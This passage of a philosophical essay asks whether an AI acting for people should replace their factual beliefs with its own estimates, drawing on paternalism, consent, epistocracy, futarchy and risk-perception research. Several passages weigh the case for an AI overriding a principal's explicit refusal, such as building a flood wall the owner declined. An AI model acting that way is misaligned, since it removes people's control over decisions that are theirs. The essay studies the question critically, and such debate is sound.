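The same kind of response can also make safety measures less effective. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz point out that people adjust their behaviour to how safe things seem. They handle a knife differently if it looks very sharp, and drive differently on a road that looks difficult. If the flood barrier stopped most floods but not the worst ones, Ben might start storing his hay in the low field, and he would then lose more in a bad flood than before.

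An AI can use its own probabilities to judge which outcomes are likely to be good for Ben, but it still needs his actual beliefs to predict what he will do. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, found that in many situations the best change in policy depends on how far the regulator's beliefs are from other people's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk.

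### When correcting a belief is paternalism

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. It can apply to the person's means or ends. Giving Fred the box with the diamond in it corrects his means, because he wanted the diamond. Giving him a savings account instead, because the AI considers diamonds frivolous, would correct his ends. Belief replacement aims to correct only means, but it can override people's ends if the AI has misread their values, as it could with Ana.

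John Stuart Mill gave the classic case for correcting a person's means in *On Liberty*. An officer sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill thought the officer could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) reads Mill as saying that people should inform others if they can, and intervene only if they can't. Mill's example doesn't settle what the director in Happyville should do, because the director had plenty of time to warn people and did so, but it didn't work.

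Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which means interfering only with people who don't understand what they are doing, from hard paternalism, which means interfering even with people who do. Grossmann cites Richard Arneson and Danny Scoccia, who define paternalism more narrowly. They hold that interfering with someone because they lack knowledge is paternalistic only if it conflicts with what they would want if fully informed. On that definition, an AI that builds Ana's own wall against her wishes isn't being paternalistic as long as she would want the wall if she knew what the AI knows.

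Grossmann has two objections. A policy usually covers many people who know different amounts, so some of them would reject it even with full information. Someone also has to decide which information is relevant, and others may disagree. The first objection is especially serious for an AI with many principals. Among a thousand homeowners who all refuse a wall, some may have misjudged the river while others don't much mind floods. If the AI builds walls for everyone, it helps the first group but overrides the values of the second. Whichever definition is used, Ana refused the wall and it is being built anyway.

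Ben's case is different because the shared barrier isn't worth its cost to him, even at the AI's estimate of 25%. The AI therefore can't claim to be building it for his own good. It is making him pay for Ana's protection, which might be fair but isn't paternalism, and the error in his own estimate of 40% doesn't justify charging him.

It also matters whether the AI stops people from doing something or only declines to do it for them. If Happyville's director refuses to build the plant, the residents can still buy filters. Banning the filters would be much more intrusive. Similarly, someone whose AI won't buy a useless medicine can usually buy it themselves, unless the AI also controls their money.

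### When someone else bears the risk

Suppose Ben has an old fuel tank uphill from Ana's well. He is sure it won't leak, but the AI estimates a 30% chance that it will. If the AI makes him empty it, this isn't paternalism, because the purpose is to protect Ana. Ben may have a right to risk his own house, but not Ana's drinking water. Ana's beliefs don't settle the matter either. If she is terrified of a tank that is already empty, her fear doesn't entitle her to make Ben pay to dig it up.

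In Portney's second question, the substance in Happyville's water now comes from industrial pollution, the $1,000 figure comes from a survey, and the polluter faces a lawsuit. The experts still find no evidence that the substance causes cancer. Portney asks anyone who answered a million to the first question whether they would also support a judgment of a million dollars a year against the polluter.

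One can consistently support the treatment plant and reject the damages, because the residents would be spending their own money on their belief in the first case and the polluter's money in the second. But Portney changed several things at once, so some people might reject the damages only because they distrust surveys, in which people can say they would pay $1,000 without having to pay it. Someone who thinks fear is a real harm might still hold the polluter responsible for part of it.

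The case for using an outside estimate is strongest when one person's actions put another at risk. If Ana and Ben disagree about the tank, their separate probabilities can't both determine what happens to it. Most decisions an AI makes for many people will be like this, because what it does for one affects the others. The paternalism objection then matters less, but people can still ask who gave the AI the authority to decide.

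### Actual and hypothetical consent

The simplest source of authority is consent, but people can consent because of a false belief. Doctors must treat mistaken agreement differently from mistaken refusal. A patient's consent to surgery isn't valid if the surgeon misled them about the risks, but a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even for a bad reason. On this model, Ana's mistake about the river would be a reason to explain the odds to her again, but it wouldn't cancel her refusal.

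The division of work between doctors and patients also resembles belief replacement. The doctor supplies the facts, such as a 90% chance that an operation will relieve the pain and a 2% chance of a serious infection, and the patient decides whether the relief is worth the risk. But the patient combines those probabilities with their own values and makes the choice. With belief replacement, the AI does both, and the patient may be given an operation they refused. The closest medical parallel is an emergency with an unconscious patient, when the doctor relies on medical facts and a best guess about what the patient would want, but only because the patient can't answer.

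A defender of belief replacement could instead appeal to hypothetical consent and tell Ana, "You would agree if you knew what I know." Harsanyi made this kind of argument in 1977. As Hédoin explains, he wanted to count only people's "true" preferences, those they would have after careful thought and with all relevant information. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, resentment or malice. That second filter has nothing to do with facts, which shows how easily someone who starts by correcting people's errors can go on to correct their values.

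Hédoin's main objection is that this approach can't account for autonomy, because it describes what would satisfy a person's corrected preferences but not whether the person had any part in choosing it. It is also misleading to say that Happyville's residents would agree if they knew what the experts found. They already know but lack trust, so the claim really means that they would agree if they believed the director. People would agree with almost any claim, including a false one, if they believed the person making it. An AI could also simulate how its principals would vote if they were better informed, but this is still hypothetical consent.

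The political philosopher Estlund has a stronger version called normative consent. If it would be wrong for someone to refuse an authority, the refusal doesn't count, and they are bound as if they had agreed. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent can't establish political authority, and that even if it could, people would owe obedience to whichever procedure makes the best decisions rather than to democracy. For belief replacement, that would mean an AI could gain authority over people just by being accurate enough, even if they all refused it.

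### Agreeing in advance

People could also hand over the decision before any dispute. Ana might tell the AI to always use its own flood probabilities, whatever she says later. It would then act as a trustee, who uses its own judgment of her interests, rather than a delegate, who decides as she would. This is real consent, and she can limit it. She might hand over decisions about floods and repairs but keep those about her health, and the man who wants the burial rites could exclude religion entirely.

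To delegate well, though, Ana has to choose a reliable expert. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority has to rest on making up for other people's unreliability or similar shortcomings. It is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't leave people with much the same problems as before. If Ana is bad at judging floods, she may also be bad at judging who is good at it. The AI's record helps because she can check it without knowing anything about rivers. But rare events have no such record, so she would have to rely on her own judgment when she most needs help.

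Delegation also works best for those who need it least, because people who hand over their factual decisions already trust the AI, and many of them would have accepted its estimate anyway. Nobody in Happyville would agree to delegate. Before a shared machine exists, people can bargain over how it will treat their beliefs, as Critch's theorem describes, but anyone who is born or moves to the river later has no part in the bargain.

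Hédoin suggests that a liberal justification of paternalism depends on whether reasonable people could recognise their own failings and voluntarily accept a collective rule that doesn't always follow their preferences. Ana and Ben might accept such a rule for floods, just as the two scientists who disagreed about the electron could accept a method before they knew what result it would give. The rule would have to be public, and Ana and Ben would have to be able to refuse it.

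### Being right and being in charge

Epistocracy, government in which people who know more have more power, raises many of the same questions as belief replacement, and political philosophers have argued about it for much longer. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. He still asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that people who know better should therefore be in charge.

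Estlund holds that nobody has authority over others without a justification that all qualified (roughly, reasonable) points of view could accept. For example, suppose one religion is true and everything its priests say about how to live follows from it. The priests still can't claim authority over everyone on the grounds that they are right, because reasonable people disagree about which religion is true.

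Whether Estlund's requirement protects the residents of Happyville depends on whether they count as qualified. If rejecting the findings of ten excellent scientists makes them unreasonable, their objection doesn't count. But if officials have lied to them before, their distrust may be reasonable even though it has led them to a false conclusion, and the director can't override them just by pointing to the evidence. The requirement doesn't specify which description fits, so whoever decides that largely determines whether the director may override them.

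The requirement may also rule out too much. If it blocks rule by experts, it might block democracy as well, because a reasonable person could object that most voters know very little. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* accepts that epistocracy seems to fail the requirement, but argues that universal suffrage is more unjust because citizens have a right to competence from anyone who exercises power over them. By the same reasoning, if Ana's mistaken estimate of 5% keeps the village from building a barrier, her neighbours could complain that their safety depends on her error.

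Landa and Pevnick (2019) summarise two objections that most democratic theorists accept. The first is that people will reasonably disagree about who the better-informed citizens are. The second is that this group might be biased, perhaps without knowing it, in ways that make its decisions worse. For an AI that forecasts floods, a public record goes some way towards answering the first objection but is much less help with the second. Suppose the AI gives a 25% chance of a flood on each of a thousand rivers, half of them in rich districts and half in poor ones. If 75 rivers flood in the rich districts and 175 in the poor ones, the total is 250, and the AI looks perfectly calibrated. But the true rates were 15% in the rich districts and 35% in the poor ones, so the AI built too much flood protection for the rich and too little for the poor. People in the poor districts would have a good reason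 to object, but they could discover it only if they could see the results broken down by district.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes futarchy, a form of government that openly separates facts from values. Voters say what they want, and elected representatives oversee how national welfare is measured after the fact. Speculators then bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson's reason is that democracies often combine information badly, while speculative markets do it very well. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he said that democracy combines both values and information, and that he wants to change only how it handles information.

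Suppose Ana and Ben's village votes to measure welfare by their combined losses, including what they pay for the barrier. Traders can buy and sell two contracts that each pay an amount equal to the losses, one if the village builds the barrier and the other if it doesn't. The exchange refunds all trades in the contract for the rejected option. If traders put the chance of a flood at 25%, the first contract trades at 20 and the second at 30. The village builds the barrier because building has the lower expected loss.

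Ana and Ben lose their veto here too, but they can challenge the estimate by trading. Ana thinks the second contract is worth only 6, so she can sell it at 30 and lower the price, while Ben thinks it is worth 48 and can buy it. If Ben knows something about the culvert, he can profit by trading on it, which improves the estimate. They have no such way to challenge an AI that does not disclose its reasoning.

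Betting takes money, though, so a poor resident with good information may not be able to move the price much. If the village builds the barrier, Ana's bet is also refunded, and she earns nothing for having been right. Prices can also mislead. If traders expect the village to build only after alarming gauge readings, they will see building as a sign of bad news as well as a protection against it.

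The residents of Happyville could still get their treatment plant by voting to count pure water as part of welfare for its own sake. If pure water counted for enough, the traders would have to approve the plant. Nobody could tell from the vote whether the residents really value pure water or only want to avoid cancer. If they do value it, the system is working as it should. If they only want to avoid cancer, they have got around the market by recording a mistaken belief as a value.

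Futarchy is easier to defend than an AI acting alone against Estlund's objection that expertise doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule, because voters could adopt and repeal it. Those who voted against it would still have to live with its decisions, but that is true of any democratic procedure.

### Whether people inform others or choose for them

Grossmann ran two experiments to find out when people who know more leave others free to choose. In both, a chooser had a choice between €15 for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and otherwise nothing, worth €16 on average. A decider who knew the odds could either let the chooser choose or impose one of the options. The deciders' pay didn't depend on the choice.

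In the first experiment, 300 students made this decision for choosers who would either see between zero and a thousand draws from the lottery before choosing or know the exact odds. The more the choosers knew, the less often deciders imposed an option.

The second experiment had 600 deciders, also students, and compared several situations.

| What the chooser knew about the odds | Deciders who imposed an option |
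|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| Everything | 8% |
| Nothing or everything, with equal chance | 31% |
| Nothing, but the decider knew what an informed chooser would pick | 31% |

Full knowledge cut interference by more than 60%, but most deciders left even the uninformed choosers alone. Unexpectedly, the figure in the third row does not fall between the first two, and Grossmann could only speculate about why.

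About 80% of deciders told the chooser the odds when they could. Some deciders could also impose an option at the same time. In that group, 15 of the 236 who shared the odds imposed an option (6%), compared with 13 of the 54 who withheld them (24%). Grossmann estimates that about 3% of people withhold information so that they can justify stepping in. Deciders were about 13 percentage points less likely to share the odds if they expected an uninformed chooser to pick the option they themselves preferred.

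The last row of the table is the most relevant to belief replacement. These deciders knew which option the chooser would want if he knew the odds, which is the knowledge that hypothetical consent requires. Many who intervened used it, but their own preferences seemed to matter about as much. Those who intervened also leaned towards the safe €15. They imposed it 80% of the time when both they and the informed chooser preferred it, but imposed the lottery only 52% of the time when both preferred the lottery. Nearly half of this last group, which had only 23 people, gave the chooser an option that neither wanted.

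People who acted on someone else's informed preferences therefore mixed in their own views about what was sensible, even in a simple choice. An AI might do this less, or differently. The experiment also involved small sums, and its choosers lacked information, whereas Happyville's residents had heard the facts and rejected them. Students may not treat disbelief the same way they treat ignorance.

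### What a defender can offer

A defender of belief replacement can reply that acting on a belief one knows to be false also fails people. The director who gives in and builds the plant will spend a million dollars of the residents' money every year without preventing any cancers. If an AI uses Ana's 5% estimate while its own is 25%, and her house then floods, she could fairly ask why it didn't use what it knew. "You told me not to" is a good answer only if she had heard the 25% estimate and rejected it.

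A defender of replacing people's beliefs should first offer to tell them which beliefs the AI has replaced and why. This disclosure doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the AI keeps using its own estimate, and people's answers may improve that estimate. But disclosure alone doesn't give people a say in whether their beliefs are replaced. If the AI also waits for them to agree, it loses the entire gain in accuracy in places like Happyville, where they never will.

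People may also discount what they hear. *Robin, Radon, and Regulation* describes Hanson's argument about why regulators ban products instead of just putting warnings on them. Regulators tend to care more about safety than the public does, so if they only warn against something, people will conclude that it can't be very dangerous. An AI with a reputation for caution could have the same problem. If Ana hears "25%" and assumes that the real figure is below 10%, she will keep refusing the barrier, even though she listened to the AI and reasoned sensibly.

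A right to contest gives people more power, because someone else can overturn the AI's decision. Suppose the AI and its principals disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right about 80. A reviewer who overturns half of the AI's 20 mistakes adds 10 correct answers, but overturning one in eight of its 80 correct answers cancels that gain. Appeals improve accuracy only if the reviewer is more than four times as likely to overturn a mistake as a correct answer. If the AI is right about 95 of the 100 questions, that figure rises to 19 times. As AI systems improve, appeals become harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, and the case for them has to rest more on people's right to an answer.

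Opting out protects people who don't want the AI's beliefs used for them at all. If a thousand people in Ana's position could each have a private wall, the AI expects each wall to save its owner a net 15 units. If 200 of them opt out, the total expected gain falls from 15,000 units to 12,000. If the AI is wrong and the true chance of a flood is 5%, each wall wastes 5 units, and those who opted out avoid that loss. This is similar to what some economists call asymmetric paternalism. *Psychology implies paternalism?* describes its aim as helping people who would otherwise regret what they do, while placing very little burden on those who know what they are doing.

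An opt-out gives people real control only if they know about it and can use it easily. Someone who has never noticed the setting hasn't consented to having their beliefs replaced. The people who disagree most strongly with the AI are also the most likely to opt out. Some of these people will be right, but the others will keep their errors.

The shared barrier is a harder case because it protects the whole riverbank, so Ben can't opt out. If either he or Ana can veto it, the two of them together lose 10 units on average by the AI's estimate. If neither can, Ana could still compensate Ben with no loss of accuracy, but she would agree only if she believed the 25% figure.

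## Disputes over risk in which facts and values were mixed

Governments already try to do something like belief replacement. An agency that regulates pesticides or nuclear waste is supposed to take its aims from the public and its facts from scientists, but the two groups often disagree about which dangers are serious. *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked 31 environmental problems, with indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas) and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In polls from about the same time, the public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution, and much less about indoor air. The agency's science advisers recommended that it focus on the problems where it could reduce risk the most. If the experts were right about radon, that could mean spending at least as much on it as on cleaning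 up toxic waste sites, which wasn't what the public wanted.

### Sunstein's case for the experts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sided with the experts in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". Belief replacement applies the same principle to an AI instead of a government agency.

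Sunstein thinks many public fears are blunders because people judge risks with mental shortcuts. For example, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate tornadoes and underestimate diabetes. Feelings also distort their judgment. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) describes how people who hear that an unfamiliar technology is dangerous tend to conclude that it has few benefits, even though nobody has told them about its benefits.

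Sunstein's remedy is to give more power to expert agencies that are shielded from politics and compare costs with benefits. Scientists estimate how many people a hazard will kill, and economists estimate how much people value their safety, often from the extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra $100 a year for an additional one-in-100,000 chance of dying, then 100,000 workers accept a total of $10 million for one expected death. A rule that saves two lives a year is then worth $20 million a year, even if the public thinks it will save fifty.

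On this view, the agency still respects people's values, because the $10 million comes from their own choices. Defenders of the view can add that people would agree with the scientists if they thought more carefully. Some evidence supports this. People make more mistakes when they are rushed or distracted, and those who rely more on intuition are more likely to believe that homeopathy works.

### Fears that express values

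Other researchers, notably the psychologist Paul Slovic, had argued that ordinary people mean more by "risk" than experts do. People worry more about dangers they can't control, didn't choose, or that could kill many people at once. According to Bostrom, people can roughly rank hazards by how many deaths they cause each year, but their judgments of risk also depend on these qualities. So someone who fears nuclear waste more than cars may know that cars kill more people.

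Margolis (1997), in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, doubts that these qualities cause the fear. Margolis suggests that people often see only the danger or only the opportunity in a choice, miss the trade-off between them, and afterwards give whatever reason fits. For example, they say driving is voluntary, although most people have to drive and nobody chooses to meet a drunk driver.

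Margolis also points out that fear can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. In 1986, a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste got stuck under an overpass in New York. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the local news covered it intensely because people were already afraid of nuclear waste. A history of accidents is one of the qualities associated with public fear of a risk, but in this case the fear came before the accident. If Margolis is right, an AI that disregarded the reasons people give for their fears would lose less of what they value than Slovic's account implies. But Margolis only sketches the argument, and even if some of these reasons are excuses, others may not be.

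Kahan, Slovic, Braman and Gastil (2006) argued in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, that Sunstein had overlooked cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's idea of how society should work. The theory places people on two scales, from individualism to a preference for collective solutions and from hierarchy to equality. People who favour both hierarchy and individualism tend to think industry is fairly safe, because regulating it would suggest that business leaders and markets had failed. Egalitarians, who often see industry as a source of injustice, are more inclined to believe it is dangerous.

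This helps explain why beliefs about unrelated risks go together. In a 2016 survey that Christiansen and Hallsson cite, 79% of liberal Democrats in the US but only 15% of conservative Republicans thought that humans were warming the climate. People who reject that view are also more likely to oppose gun control and to think that nuclear power is safe. Scientists tend to think nuclear power is safe too. If one side simply reasoned worse than the other, we would expect it to disagree with scientists about nuclear power as well as the climate.

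Kahan and colleagues concluded that when experts dismiss a fear, they also dismiss the view of society it expresses. Kahan's *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) accepts that experts know more about the size of risks, but does not accept that they are especially qualified to decide which vision of society the law should express. Kahan also thought the best defence of Sunstein's approach might be that it avoids conflict. If officials talk only about costs and deaths, nobody has to argue about whose way of life the law endorses. An AI that gave only probabilities might calm people in the same way, but they might not notice that it had taken a side.

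Most risks don't divide people like this. Kahan's *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge—and Ignorance* compares risk perceptions with political outlook among 1,800 Americans in 2014 and finds that only some risks were polarised. Christiansen and Hallsson give artificial sweeteners, mobile-phone radiation and, in the US, genetically modified food as examples of risks without a cultural conflict. On these topics, people who understand more science agree more with scientists, as Sunstein would expect. But topics can become divisive. Climate change wasn't especially divisive in the early 1990s, so if an AI kept a fixed list of "purely factual" topics, the list would eventually be out of date.

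### The skin cream experiment

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues tested whether better reasoning brings people closer to the facts. They measured the numeracy (skill at reasoning with numbers) of 1,111 American adults, then showed them results from an invented study. Some saw a study of a skin cream. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces this work back to the dispute with Sunstein.

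| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The users were less likely to get better, with 75% improving compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. The cream looks effective at first because more than twice as many people got better with it as without it. Fewer than half of the participants got the right answer. People with higher numeracy were more likely to answer correctly, whatever their politics.

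Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a gun control study. The rows were now cities with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime had gone down or up. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct reading was that crime fell with a ban in one version and rose in the other.

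Liberals were likely to find the right answer when it was that crime fell, especially if they were good with numbers. Conservatives rarely found it, and better numeracy didn't help them. The pattern reversed when the right answer was that crime rose. When the right answer suited their politics, participants with low numeracy were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, and those with high numeracy were about 45 points more likely.

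Kahan and colleagues argue that people accept the tempting first answer when they like it and check the numbers when they don't, so those who are better at checking end up disagreeing more. This is a problem for the claim that people would agree with experts if they thought harder.

However, the effect of numeracy is less certain than the effect of politics. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson et al., 2021) repeated the experiment and again found that people tended to give answers that suited their politics, but it found no good evidence that this bias grew with numeracy in the way the theory predicts.

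Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, had already argued that cultural cognition is a product of people's limited rationality rather than a competing explanation. For example, people take on beliefs from those around them, which can spread mistakes. The experiment fits that view well. Someone who reads the table wrongly because they like gun control has still made an arithmetic mistake, and an AI that read the table correctly for them wouldn't be overriding anything they value.

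Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such beliefs as failures of reasoning. But they admitted they were ambivalent about when these beliefs deserve respect, and said they had overstated their position if they had seemed to say that every such belief does, however wrong. The experiment can't settle the remaining disagreement because it didn't test whether people would change their minds about handgun bans after learning what the table showed.

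### What each theory implies for policy

Christiansen and Hallsson think that, ideally, a democracy would respond to the preferences people would have if none of their beliefs contradicted established science. Belief replacement has a similar goal, but they object to the method. We may be able to tell that people wouldn't want a particular ban if they knew the facts, but it's much harder to tell what they would want instead. As with the different readings of Ana, the demand for a ban doesn't even show that people have the facts wrong.

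They doubt that Sunstein's cost-benefit analysis solves this problem. The pay that people accept for a dangerous job may be a poor guide to how they value the risk from a factory next door. The mental shortcuts that distort people's beliefs probably distort these valuations too. In surveys, some people object to pricing public goods and answer with zero or an absurdly large amount, and analysts usually discard those answers. A government therefore gives too much weight to false beliefs if it follows people's stated preferences, and too little weight to their values if it ignores those preferences.

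Kahan and colleagues argue that people who learned that their culture had biased their view of the facts would mostly keep their policy preferences. If so, people's current preferences are already their informed preferences, and a government could simply follow them.

Christiansen and Hallsson answer that correcting people's beliefs sometimes changes what they want. They cite a 2007 study in which reducing bias brought opponents' policy preferences closer together. Kahan and Braman themselves found, in research on self-defence cases, that people's values affected their judgments mainly by changing what they thought had happened.

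Christiansen and Hallsson also argue that preferences that would survive any facts may not deserve much respect. Suppose a supporter of industry comes to believe that a factory's chemical is making its neighbours seriously ill, but still opposes any limits on it. That person seems not to care about the neighbours. An opponent of industry who accepts that the chemical is harmless but still wants to ban it seems to want to restrict industry for its own sake. The argument is persuasive in the first case but less so in the second, since someone might oppose even a harmless factory because it would change the character of the town. They do accept a milder case, in which someone who has overestimated a risk still supports strict rules because they care much more about health than about business.

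Belief replacement faces a harder problem if accepting a fact would change people's values. An AI that combined Ana's present values with the facts would then act on preferences that she doesn't have now and wouldn't have after learning the facts. Christiansen and Hallsson think this possibility supports deliberation, in which real people hear the evidence and one another's arguments and can change both their beliefs and their values.

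The way evidence is presented can affect whether people accept it. In a 2015 study by Kahan and colleagues, people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were more willing to accept research on the dangers of climate change if they had first read about geoengineering, meaning large-scale technical measures against warming. Such measures don't require restricting business, so the research was less threatening to their values.

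Christiansen and Hallsson warn that people can accept a policy without getting what they wanted from it. Their example is a French law that allowed abortion only in an "emergency" but let each woman decide whether there was one. The law satisfied conservatives in principle but gave them almost nothing in practice.

Christiansen and Hallsson argue that when the evidence supports a range of figures, scientific experts shouldn't be the ones to choose among them. Suppose hydrologists could defend any figure from 10% to 25% for the chance of a flood. That range includes the barrier's break-even point of one in six, so whoever chooses the figure decides whether to build it. Anyone who called Ana's 10% a mistake would be deciding for her that the barrier should be built.

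### How values get into an estimate

Even a figure that everyone accepts can contain a value judgment. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic argues that danger is real but that people have to decide how to define risk. He argues that the definition determines which option looks best, and so calls defining risk "an exercise in power".

American coal mining shows how this works. The first three columns of figures below come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table by the US Mine Safety and Health Administration. The mines produced roughly 420 million tons in 1954 and 440 million in 1962.

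| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners | Deaths per million tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 283,705 | 396 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| 1962 | 161,286 | 289 | 1.79 | 0.66 |

Deaths per ton of coal fell by about 30%, while deaths per miner rose by about 28%, because far fewer miners were producing slightly more coal. Both figures are correct. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal has good reason to look at deaths per ton, while someone deciding whether to become a miner needs to know deaths per miner. An official who quoted the per-ton figure to tell miners they were wrong to think their work had become more dangerous wouldn't be correcting a factual mistake.

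The choice of years matters too. In 1957, 478 of 254,725 miners died, or 1.88 per thousand. Mining was slightly safer in 1962 than in 1957, even for individual miners.

Experts also choose which harms to count. Bostrom notes that some assessments concentrate on cancer and leave out nerve damage or reduced fertility, or count deaths but not illness. Experts then have to combine the harms they count. Suppose one power plant kills one person every year, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 500. The second plant is safer on average, at half a death a year, but much more dangerous in the worst case.

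Scientists' judgments of risk vary with where they work. Bostrom cites research by Barke and Jenkins-Smith, who found that university scientists tended to see greater risks in nuclear power and radioactive waste than those who worked as business consultants. This is a reason to find out whose judgments went into an estimate, though it doesn't show which group was right.

Experts also make a value judgment when they decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers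 call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

Suppose an adviser has to say whether the water in Ana's well is safe, and judges that wrongly calling it safe would do 90 units of harm and wrongly calling it unsafe would do 10. If *p* is the probability that the water is safe, the expected harm is 90(1 − *p*) from calling it safe and 10*p* from calling it unsafe. The adviser should therefore call it safe only if *p* is above 90%. Another adviser, who thinks both mistakes are equally bad, would call it safe if *p* is above 50%. If both put the probability at 80%, the first will call the water unsafe and the second will call it safe, although they agree about the evidence.

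In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. One of her examples is dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling the borderline slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessary regulation, while calling them harmless may leave people unprotected. A regulator who sees only the final number of tumours can't tell how the pathologists handled those slides.

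### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Scientists also usually don't know how people will use their results. For example, a batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and these uses call for different levels of confidence that it is safe. Ana's adviser could report that the well has an 80% chance of being safe and let Ana decide whether that is good enough.

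Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 80%. Jeffrey responded that being 80% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence. This seems right, and it suits belief replacement well. An AI can use 80% in its calculations without deciding whether the water is "safe". It could also give each of Douglas's slides a probability of showing cancer and carry those probabilities through the whole analysis, which a computer could do easily though a pathologist would find it tedious.

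The one-in-six threshold for the flood barrier depends only on the barrier's cost and what Ana and Ben would lose in a flood, so the AI doesn't have to decide whether a flood is "likely". As long as the AI knows their losses and everyone agrees on what counts as a flood, Jeffrey's method keeps its estimate separate from their values.

But somebody still has to choose the categories, which means deciding which differences between floods matter to people. Suppose the AI's 25% is made up of a 10% chance of a deep flood and a 15% chance of a shallow one. Ana would lose 100 units in a deep flood and 20 in a shallow one, and Ben would lose 20 and 4. Ana's expected loss is then 10 + 3 = 13 units and Ben's is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. The total, 15.6 units, is less than the 20 units the barrier costs, so the AI shouldn't build it. When the AI treated all floods alike, it expected a loss of 30 units and built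 the barrier. Its 25% was right in both cases, so even a perfect record of predicting floods wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The AI's designers also have to choose a model. Bostrom gives the example of estimating someone's chance of dying in a car crash over a holiday weekend from the previous year's figures. Those figures average over different drivers, roads and weather, and somebody has to judge which of these factors are relevant. The designers could include several models and weight each one by its probability, but they can't include models nobody has thought of. They also have to decide where to look hardest for errors, which depends partly on which errors they think would be worst. So Jeffrey's approach removes the judgment about when to call something true, but the designers still have to judge what to study and how to describe it.

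### Signs that a factual correction is deciding a value question

One can start by asking people whether accepting the correction would change their minds. Ben still refuses the barrier at a probability of 25%, so the argument with him is about who should pay to protect Ana. People can't always predict how they would react, particularly when a fact threatens their view of society, but a clear "no" is a good reason to stop arguing about the probability and ask what else they object to.

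Words like "safe", "negligible" and "effective" are another sign that a dispute mixes facts and values, because they depend on an unstated threshold. If the AI tells Ana that her well is safe and she disagrees, it should give her the probability of harm. She may have the same estimate but want to be surer before she drinks the water.

It also helps to repeat the calculation with another reasonable measure, starting year or category. If the answer changes, as it does for coal mining and for the two kinds of flood, the choice of measure, year or category needs a reason that the people affected can examine. The same applies when a correction uses one figure from the range the evidence allows. If every figure in the range leads to the same decision, the choice doesn't matter much.

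Sometimes a correction doesn't address what people were complaining about. If residents oppose a waste site because nobody consulted them, telling them that the cancer risk is low doesn't answer their objection. Uneven standards of evidence are harder to spot. Someone may demand several large studies before calling a chemical harmful but accept one small study as proof that it is harmless. They are making a value judgment, which may be defensible, that unnecessary regulation is a worse mistake than leaving a harmful chemical unregulated.

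It is also worth checking whether experts who accept the same data make different recommendations, and whether those differences correlate with their politics or employers. Agreement among copies of one AI system is weak evidence here, because the copies would share any political defaults.

People can misuse these signs by claiming that every fact they dislike is an attack on their values. Participants who read the handgun table had to say which group of cities was more likely to see crime fall, and the right answer doesn't depend on one's views about guns. Telling someone that they misread the table therefore corrects a factual error. Telling them that a city should keep or repeal its ban because of the table goes further, since it assumes that the ban caused the difference in crime and that crime matters more than anything else at stake.

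## Whether better-informed people would want different things

Replacing someone's beliefs matters only if correcting a fact changes which choice best fits their values. Using the AI's figure of 25% changes the choice for Ana but not for Ben. If most people are like Ben, it will rarely matter whose beliefs the AI uses.

Researchers have used two methods to find out how often better information changes what people want. Some use surveys to simulate what people would want if they knew more. Others give people facts in randomised experiments and see whether their preferences change. The simulations usually show bigger changes than the experiments do.

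### Simulating an informed public

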